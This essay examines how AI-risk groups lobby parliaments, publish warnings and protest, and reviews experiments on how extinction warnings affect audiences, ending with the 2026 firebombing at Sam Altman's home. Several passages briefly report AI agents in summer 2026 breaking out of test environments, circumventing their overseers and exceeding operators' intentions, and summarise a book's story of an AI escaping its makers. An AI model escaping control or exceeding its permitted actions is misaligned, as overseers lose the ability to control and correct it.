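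AI companies spend their time with those ministers. The evaluators searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department's meetings about AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. This is roughly the access that Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict, and three people briefing backbenchers can't match it. However, technology ministers have to meet technology companies, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on Parliament.

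ControlAI's supporters have questioned the government in Parliament. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a debate by asking how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Lords also debated an international moratorium that month. According to Westminster Brief, the government told peers that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable, and that its AI Security Institute would watch for new risks.

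In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

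On 8 September Sobel introduced a more ambitious bill, which ControlAI had written. It would ban anyone from developing or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, circumvent or subvert the human authorities responsible. The government could monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that someone could use to build such a system.

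Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it should not go out of date the way Leicht said a limit on computing power would. But nobody can observe what a system can do until somebody has built it, so the ban would depend on specialists deciding which precursors to restrict, and they might disagree badly. Some of the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 had already circumvented the people in charge of them, and a lawyer could argue about whether those agents came close to meeting the definition.

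The bill was never likely to pass, because a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support. The government refused to back it and said it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Former ministers and officials can say things that serving ones cannot, but their signatures are still evidence that officials don't automatically dismiss talk of extinction.

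On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake opened the first debate in the main chamber of the House of Commons on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). So within two years, ControlAI had led lawmakers to debate and propose laws on a subject most of them had never considered, but it had not persuaded the government to adopt any of its proposals.

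### What moved the prime minister

AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He later admitted that colleagues had to persuade him to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place in the Cabinet. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He read them part of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* also reports that he set up a Cabinet committee on AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair it.

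This is the best British evidence that officials advised by experts make policy. The institute works inside the government, and its letter helped to change the prime minister's priorities. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted by The Week, attributed the change to the letter and to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, in which the attackers appear to have used AI.

But the institute gave its advice when AI was already a prominent public issue. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in salience since July. Another commentator thought Downing Street felt it had to show it was in control of the issue. An equally worrying letter might have had less effect a year earlier. Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter, so its private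 advice became a public warning within days.

ControlAI's supporters can point out that Burnham plans to seek an AI agreement through the G20, as they had asked him to in September. But any prime minister about to host the G20 might have done the same, and the agreement he wants is different from the one they asked for. He wants AI companies to keep their systems under human control, report incidents and let independent experts check how they manage the risks, but he has not called for a ban. So far, the government is following the kind of advice that its own specialists can help carry out.

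Ministers' language has changed more than their policy. In the first week of September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents that summer, including one reported by the AI Security Institute. In December, when a radio interviewer asked him about human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it" (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

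### CeSIA's private memos

A co-founder of CeSIA has explained why the group does not copy ControlAI. In Britain the prime minister comes from Parliament, and enough unhappy backbenchers can force a government to act. French voters elect their president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who need not sit in parliament. The French parliament also has less to decide about AI, because the EU has already passed the AI Act. The co-founder therefore thinks CeSIA's time is better spent on two or three well-placed people in the executive than on hundreds of deputies. About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of memos and letters to individual policymakers.

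The co-founder describes three ways an advocate can behave in meetings. A "bazooka" makes every urgent point, whatever the official is working on. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official needs that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophe. After weeks or months, the official may start calling with questions, and the assistant becomes a "trusted advisor" who can raise the dangers that most concern the advocate. Acting like a bazooka is tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members, where one bad meeting does little harm, but much riskier when three or four people who all know each other decide a country's AI policy.

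ControlAI is more patient than the word "bazooka" suggests. García Martínez once turned down an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was short. A colleague accepted and told her afterwards that visitors who rush through their talking points look like salespeople, so she now accepts the coffee.

CeSIA's most specific claim is that it helped add questions about protecting whistleblowers, and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, to a questionnaire on how companies manage the risks of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the companies' answers as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Hardly any voter would think of campaigning for either addition, so a private memo seems a sensible way to get them. But companies answer voluntarily, and although the questions might expose a dangerous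 practice, they can't stop it.

It is much harder to check who got these questions onto the list than to confirm that they are on it. Someone who works closely with French policymakers doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes for which it claimed partial credit. The co-founder conceded that CeSIA had been absent from most of the meetings that led to the bigger achievements of insider work, and that outside pressure may have made officials willing to listen.

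The same critic argued that nobody corrects mistakes in private work. When campaigners publish a bad open letter, hundreds of people point out its errors. A bad private memo might convince an adviser that everyone worried about AI is incompetent, and the group that sent it may never find out why the adviser stopped replying. Other groups would then lose access too, without knowing the memo existed. Poor insider work can therefore discredit other groups, just as a noisy protest can.

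CeSIA measures its success partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials mostly cite what they already find acceptable, so a group that seeks citations may learn to repeat what officials think and count this as influence.

CeSIA also does some public outreach. It started an international public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, and it commissioned a poll in which French supporters of red lines outnumbered opponents by nine to one. It shows this poll to advisers as proof that a measure carries little political risk. The co-founder, who writes private memos for a living, had claimed in a draft that the general public has no power, but withdrew the claim and concluded that the public affects which subjects officials are free to work on. In several countries, for example, child safety now dominates discussion of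 AI, mostly because the public cares about it rather than because experts put it first.

### How officials see catastrophic risk

CeSIA's method depends on what officials are willing to hear. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The sample is also too small to represent the whole profession.

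Most interviewees already doubted that governments' existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe, and several expected governments to act only after one. They blamed short budgets, elections, competition between countries and lack of time. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. When asked about distant dangers, those who worked on specific problems tended to steer the conversation back to what they could fix soon.

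They disagreed about how to talk about such dangers. One said that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and that officials would take "tail end risk mitigation" more seriously. Another hoped to be able to mention existential risk to a general within a few years without looking like a "doomsday prepper". This gives some support to the worry about guilt by association, though the association is with cranks rather than with campaigns against GM food or nuclear power. The minister's radio interview suggests that the word "extinction" has become less embarrassing since then, at least in London.

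The interviews also describe a small success for insider work. An adviser convinced a senior aide to a member of Congress that one kind of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and the change required the government to spend a significant amount of money on ethics research. According to the adviser, the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it.

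### What insider work costs

A group that works with a few people loses its influence when they leave. ControlAI says it had briefed Keir Starmer's office by early 2026, but Burnham replaced him as prime minister in July. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament kept their seats, so it could still ask them for bills and debates. France will elect a new president in 2027, and Emmanuel Macron can't run for a third consecutive term, so CeSIA may soon have to introduce itself to new advisers. Parliamentary support can disappear too, especially if it comes from one party. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

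Insiders are also under pressure to say only what officials find acceptable, because an adviser who raises an awkward subject risks losing access that took months to earn. CeSIA's co-founder accepts that a useful assistant who never mentions the real danger becomes a sycophant. An official who has heard only about "tail end risk mitigation" might fund a useful study and never learn that serious researchers think AI could kill everyone. García Martínez deliberately kept the word "extinction" in ControlAI's statement, which probably lost her some signatures but ensured that the people who signed knew what they were supporting.

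Reporters may also expose insider work that its backers had not advertised. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked, was paying for AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical training in government. Critics told Politico that the specialists focused lawmakers on speculative disasters and steered them towards licensing rules that would favour established companies. Open Philanthropy had given one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017. Horizon denied pushing the specialists towards any particular policy.

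Outside groups have paid for fellows in Congress for decades because congressional offices have few experts of their own. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society. The practice continued, and Horizon kept placing fellows. But the earlier story gave opponents a lasting argument that a rich donor had bought influence over AI policy, and by 2025, Leicht warned, Trump administration officials were tracing safety groups' funding themselves.

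The aide who changed a directive on behalf of an indifferent member of Congress did what Horizon's critics feared its fellows would do. Supporters of the change will call this expert advice, but opponents can reasonably object that nobody elected the aide.

ControlAI's openness hasn't protected it from similar attacks. In September 2026 the conservative website RedState published *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push*, which reported that ControlAI had helped with left-wing senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and that one of ControlAI's funders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. The article presented this as a discovery, but ControlAI had told TIME about its part in the bill six days earlier. Opponents can still object to Tallinn's money, but it is harder for them to make a scandal of ControlAI's work on the bill when the group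 disclosed it first.

### Where officials and experts decide

France fits the insiders' premise better than Britain. A few advisers to the president and ministers settle much of what France does about AI, and most international bodies work similarly because governments send officials to them. Officials and experts also matter a great deal in Britain, as the AI Security Institute's letter shows, but lawmakers can embarrass ministers with debates and bills, and any binding law must pass Parliament. In the US Congress, a single aide can change the wording of a directive, but passing a law takes a majority of both houses.

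The effect of a briefing depends as much on the kind of decision as on the country. Nathan and Hyams conclude that governments neglect catastrophic risks for two reasons. Sometimes a risk has no department, budget line or familiar vocabulary, and an official who notices this can fix it. CeSIA's questions for the OECD are an example. In other cases, dealing with the risk would hurt the government in economic or military competition, or at the next election. Nathan and Hyams think better advice is unlikely to be enough then, and that reform would need wider support from politicians or voters. They add that dramatic talk of global catastrophe may help win that support, though it can put officials off.

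The most important proposals about AI belong mainly in the second group. Companies and governments both have strong reasons to keep building more powerful systems, and an official can't remove those reasons by improving paperwork. Insiders can help decide what an auditor should look for or when a company must report an accident, but someone with more power than an adviser has to make the company let the auditor in. In France the president could press for that, but the binding rule would probably have to come from the EU. CeSIA's co-founder says the European Parliament played a decisive part in the AI Act.

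## The 2025 book campaign and experiments on what warnings do to their audience

ControlAI warns lawmakers about extinction in individual meetings. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book that gives the general public the same warning in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligent AI made with anything like today's methods. The book is probably the bluntest public outreach on AI so far. Several researchers have tried to measure how such warnings affect the people who hear them.

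### Why MIRI turned to the public

Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. For most of its history MIRI worked on technical alignment research. In January 2024 it announced that it thought such research "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also noticed that many more people were willing to discuss the danger after ChatGPT. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority because its leaders had grown relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time.

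So MIRI turned to the public mainly because it had lost faith in research, not because it had evidence that outreach works. People who still expect researchers to solve the problem have more to lose from a campaign that annoys those researchers.

MIRI's communications manager explained the plan later in 2024. The institute wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please voters. MIRI did not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and did not think its policy goal required it.

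Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. She replied that many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. She also argued that legislators who only half understood the danger would bargain any law down to a useless compromise. She accepted that being blunt might lose MIRI some invitations in the short term. MIRI would not organise protests or try to make Yudkowsky more famous, but it was considering a short book for general readers, with a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

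### The book and its reviewers

Before publication, Soares asked sympathisers to order copies early, since advance orders help a book onto the best-seller lists, and the book reached the New York Times list. He and Yudkowsky then gave talks and many interviews. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what a system ends up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence that wanted almost anything other than human welfare would have no reason to keep people alive, and it would win any fight. The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes its makers. At the end, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty and suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision.

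The endorsements came from well outside the usual circle, as MIRI had hoped. They included Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and several former national security officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but said this might be a failure of his imagination.

Reviewers were divided. The Guardian's reviewer was impressed, while Stephen Marche in the New York Times compared the book to a Scientology manual. New Scientist's reviewer found the argument readable but fatally flawed. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called people who warn of AI doom useful idiots for the industry. Emily Bender had made a similar complaint in 2023, that such talk was hype. Reviewers who used guilt by association mostly linked the book to cults and corporate hype, not to campaigns against GM food or nuclear power.

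Some of the most careful criticism came from people who also worry about AI. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of the danger available to general readers. He disliked the last part and was not persuaded that disaster was nearly certain, but he hoped more people would read the book anyway. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected that the authors relied on a sudden leap in AI abilities and barely argued for it. Some campaigners complained that the safety community had wasted the launch by adding qualifications instead of repeating the message.

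This quarrel is one result of putting certainty in a title. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so even many people who thought the danger was serious could not endorse the words on the cover. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 had avoided that problem by giving no probability. No survey asked the same kinds of researchers for their opinions just before and just after the book came out, so we can't tell whether the book changed their opinions in either direction.

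### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at a public lecture at Harvard, and the audience answered the same survey before and after. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

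In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% after it. Kestin and Soares report these as 50% and 70%, the midpoints of the ranges.

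The effect was smaller than that suggests. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The table shows who changed their minds, excluding one person who had never heard of the subject.

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
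| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Sixty percent of newcomers became more worried, while no expert did and 20% of experts, only two people, became less worried. The experts also described themselves as experts only in the second survey, after an hour of discussion that may have changed how much they thought they had known.

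Self-selection affects the audience's level of worry much more than the change in it. People who attend a talk called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" are likely to be interested or worried already, and 93% of this audience agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The audience's final figures of 70% and 96% therefore can't be taken as the views of the public, or even of people at Harvard.

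The rise is better evidence, because Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers before and after the talk, but people who choose to attend may be easier to persuade than people who stay at home. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. Those who stayed may have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to a worried speaker, though the poll was anonymous. The study had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study.

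Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew little. Afterwards, those who knew little gave higher ones. If this pattern is real, public outreach could widen the gap between lay and specialist opinion without changing any specialist's mind, which would be awkward for campaigners. Ten experts are far too few to establish this, but a larger study could easily check it.

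A smaller experiment also suggests that worry is easy to raise. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. Reading the text and answering the questions took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe, and 81% said they were more in favour of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

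Wilson did not measure people's concern before the reading. He asked them afterward whether it had changed their minds, and offered three ways to say "more concerned" and only one to say "less". Twenty of the hundred participants were his friends and family. His results are a reason to run a proper trial, but they can't show how much three minutes of reading changes people's minds.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

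Bender also complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms,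 how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently make people care less about present harms. In February, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In June that effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

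One result did point towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the larger June experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction and probably due to chance. The lack of a consistent effect doesn't prove that there is none, but with this many people the experiments would probably have detected a large one.

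Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion of AI's risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Some people who worry about extinction also welcomed the result. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" but says it makes her result more credible, because it suggests that any bias she had would have worked against that result.

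The experiments tested what individuals worry about, while many critics are more concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but regulators have limited budgets and legislatures have limited time for debate. Biden's executive order covered both discrimination and the most powerful models, which suggests that governments can attend to both, though it is only one example.

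### Worry is not the same as action

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes and more likely to do so. In November 2025, two months after the book came out, Trippenbach and colleagues argued from similar evidence that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about harms that people can picture in their own lives.

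Their psychological explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They thought the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book might catch people's attention and then make them defensive. But they concede that nobody has directly shown these effects in warnings about AI. An apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did move public opinion. They explain its effect by saying that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

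Trippenbach and colleagues' message test is more useful than the theory. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed Americans sets of four short messages from a list of 18 and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs and children did best, and extinction had the lowest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues summarise extinction as coming last in every group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

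Respondents had to choose between messages, so the test shows which they preferred, not whether a message about extinction works at all. Averages can also hide the people a campaign most needs, the unusual few who start movements. A warning that had no effect on 95 people and turned five into full-time campaigners would do badly in this test. The researchers nearly admit this in a footnote, which says that warnings of mortal danger moved them and the rest of the AI safety community to act. They think the community is unusual in this respect, and it may be.

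In their June 2025 survey of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, AI as a whole ranked low among national problems, but 60% of people worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% worry about losing control of AI. People seem to worry about the gravest dangers roughly as often as they worry about jobs, but they are less willing to do anything about those dangers.

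The British research group Social Change Lab had noticed the same gap between concern and action. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it asked for money to test which harms would move people to sign petitions or join groups, and warned that messages that work in an experiment might fail in a real campaign. In March 2026 it published a trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about one of several harms from AI and then said what they would do about it. Damage to the environment mobilised people most. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

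These people had read about the subject at some length, so the low score for extinction can't just be a reaction to a short slogan. Jobs also look less promising as a theme in this trial than in the American test, which didn't include any messages about the environment, the best theme in Britain. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues had also found that people rarely saw a threat to their own job as a reason for political action, because they considered retraining their own responsibility.

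Events can change these rankings. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Politico asked 2,064 American adults whether AI might destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk, including 17% who thought it almost certain. The share who saw at least a moderate risk was 61% among people who voted for the right in 2024 and 72% among those who voted for the left. That 11-point gap is small compared with the one on climate change. On the right, 44% supported a pause in AI development, compared with 58% on the left.

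*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Neither poll can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents. But 69% of the Reuters respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which suggests that the public can face the subject, contrary to what some had supposed.

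### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the gravest dangers. After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, parents had reason to want safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Governments could use the same measures to look for catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became a single environmental cause. They admit that this might not happen, for instance if politicians stop at age limits for chatbots.

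This is a more serious problem than they suggest. An auditor working under a child safety law would check what a chatbot tells teenagers, but would have no reason to check whether it could deceive its testers. The public might also lose interest once its own complaint was resolved, as it did when nuclear tests moved underground. Leicht's warning about other causes taking over the movement applies here too. MIRI has a further reason not to lead with jobs, because it wants a worldwide halt. Governments can respond to unemployment with benefits and retraining, and to harm to children with parental controls. There is little case for a measure as drastic as a halt unless extinction is a real danger.

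A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs is also being misleading. Opponents can expose this, and voters who feel tricked may not listen to warnings about extinction later. A campaigner who cares about both can avoid this problem by saying so.

People on the other side of the dispute disagree about why extinction has not become a bigger public issue. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of the danger, and that AI policy groups worry too much about respectability because they think persuasion is the obstacle. That explanation was plausible for Parliament in 2024, where ControlAI found dozens of supporters by asking for meetings, but it is less plausible for Americans after September 2026. 80,000 Hours argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already think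 AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. It advises worried people to talk candidly to their friends and colleagues, who are more likely to listen to someone they trust.

The right message depends on what a campaign is asking for. Messages about jobs, children and the environment attract more public support, which could help win audits, accident reports and liability rules, provided someone who understands catastrophic risk helps write them. A campaign for a worldwide ban has to explain why it wants one, which means talking about extinction, even if that attracts less support. Lawmakers and their advisers are a reasonable place to begin, because a few dozen of them can start a debate, which would take many more voters.

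### What nobody has measured

All of these experiments recorded reactions within minutes or hours. None of the researchers checked a month later whether the Harvard audience still put the risk at 70%, or whether people who signed a petition had done anything else. Worry that fades in a week would be of little use to a campaign that has to wait years for a law. The fading would matter less if the same people heard the warning repeatedly, but nobody has tested repetition either.

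The experimenters also left out party leaders, a large omission given what happened with climate change. Participants read neutral headlines or short texts, or listened to a researcher. A Republican who accepts a warning from a scientist might reject the same warning from Bernie Sanders. An experiment could attach different names to the same text and compare the answers of Republicans and Democrats. This would show whether a party cue changes opinion immediately, but not whether years of such cues would produce a lasting split.

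Hardly any of this work concerns experts, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* includes an experiment in which 111 AI experts read one of four randomly assigned texts. These were a text by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. With fewer than 30 people reading each text, the experiment could have detected only a large difference between the groups.

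None of these experiments tested officials, although much of the case against public outreach is about how they react. Nobody has randomly assigned civil servants to see a public campaign and then checked whether they took fewer meetings with safety researchers. That would be difficult, but a group like ControlAI could run a smaller version. It can't brief every lawmaker at once, so it could randomly choose whom to approach first and whether to send them a popular book or a technical memo. After a few months, it could compare what the lawmakers in each group had said and signed.

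## Street protest, threats and violence

The organisers of a public movement can't choose everyone who joins it, and people who favour insider work fear that officials and voters will blame researchers for the worst thing anyone does in the movement's name. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and within days some people in Silicon Valley were blaming critics of AI.

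### Small groups with different rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now the group's largest funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and Elmore says it vets volunteers and tightly controls its message.

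Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore says she kicked them out. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which protested at OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from the company's premises.

In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Reichstadter held his outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They directed their protests at the companies instead of asking governments to act. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

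Trazzi then organised a march called Stop the AI Race, which gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd with a banner about saving jobs, but many of the real signs made sense only to people who already followed AI safety. One demand was that company heads commit to a pause if all their competitors did the same. Elmore and Nate Soares spoke, and Stop AI took part. Because the movement is so small, one violent person can easily get more attention than all the peaceful marchers.

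### The lockdown and the firebombing

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". According to Techdirt, a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Kirchner had announced that morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Kirchner was still missing the following April.

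The firebombing happened on 10 April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to kill Altman. He allegedly threw the firebomb and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say police found him carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. An outside gate at the house caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

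Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, as AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports, and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

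### The suspect's links to the campaigns

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says he held no role in the group and attended no events. It banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages before the group realised that investigators might need them.

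Common Dreams reports that Stop AI first said that, to the best of its knowledge, the attack did not involve anyone who had ever been associated with the group. Four days after the attack, Stop AI disclosed that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The disclosure made Stop AI's first statement look careless, though the group may not have counted forum users as associates.

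On this evidence, Moreno-Gama was much closer to the movement's ideas than to its organisations. According to court filings, he wrote about "impending extinction", and his lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. If he was psychotic, though, that may explain the attack better than anything he read on a forum.

### Who got the blame

Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. She named Yudkowsky, so at least one critic held one of the movement's best-known thinkers partly responsible. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology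 extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

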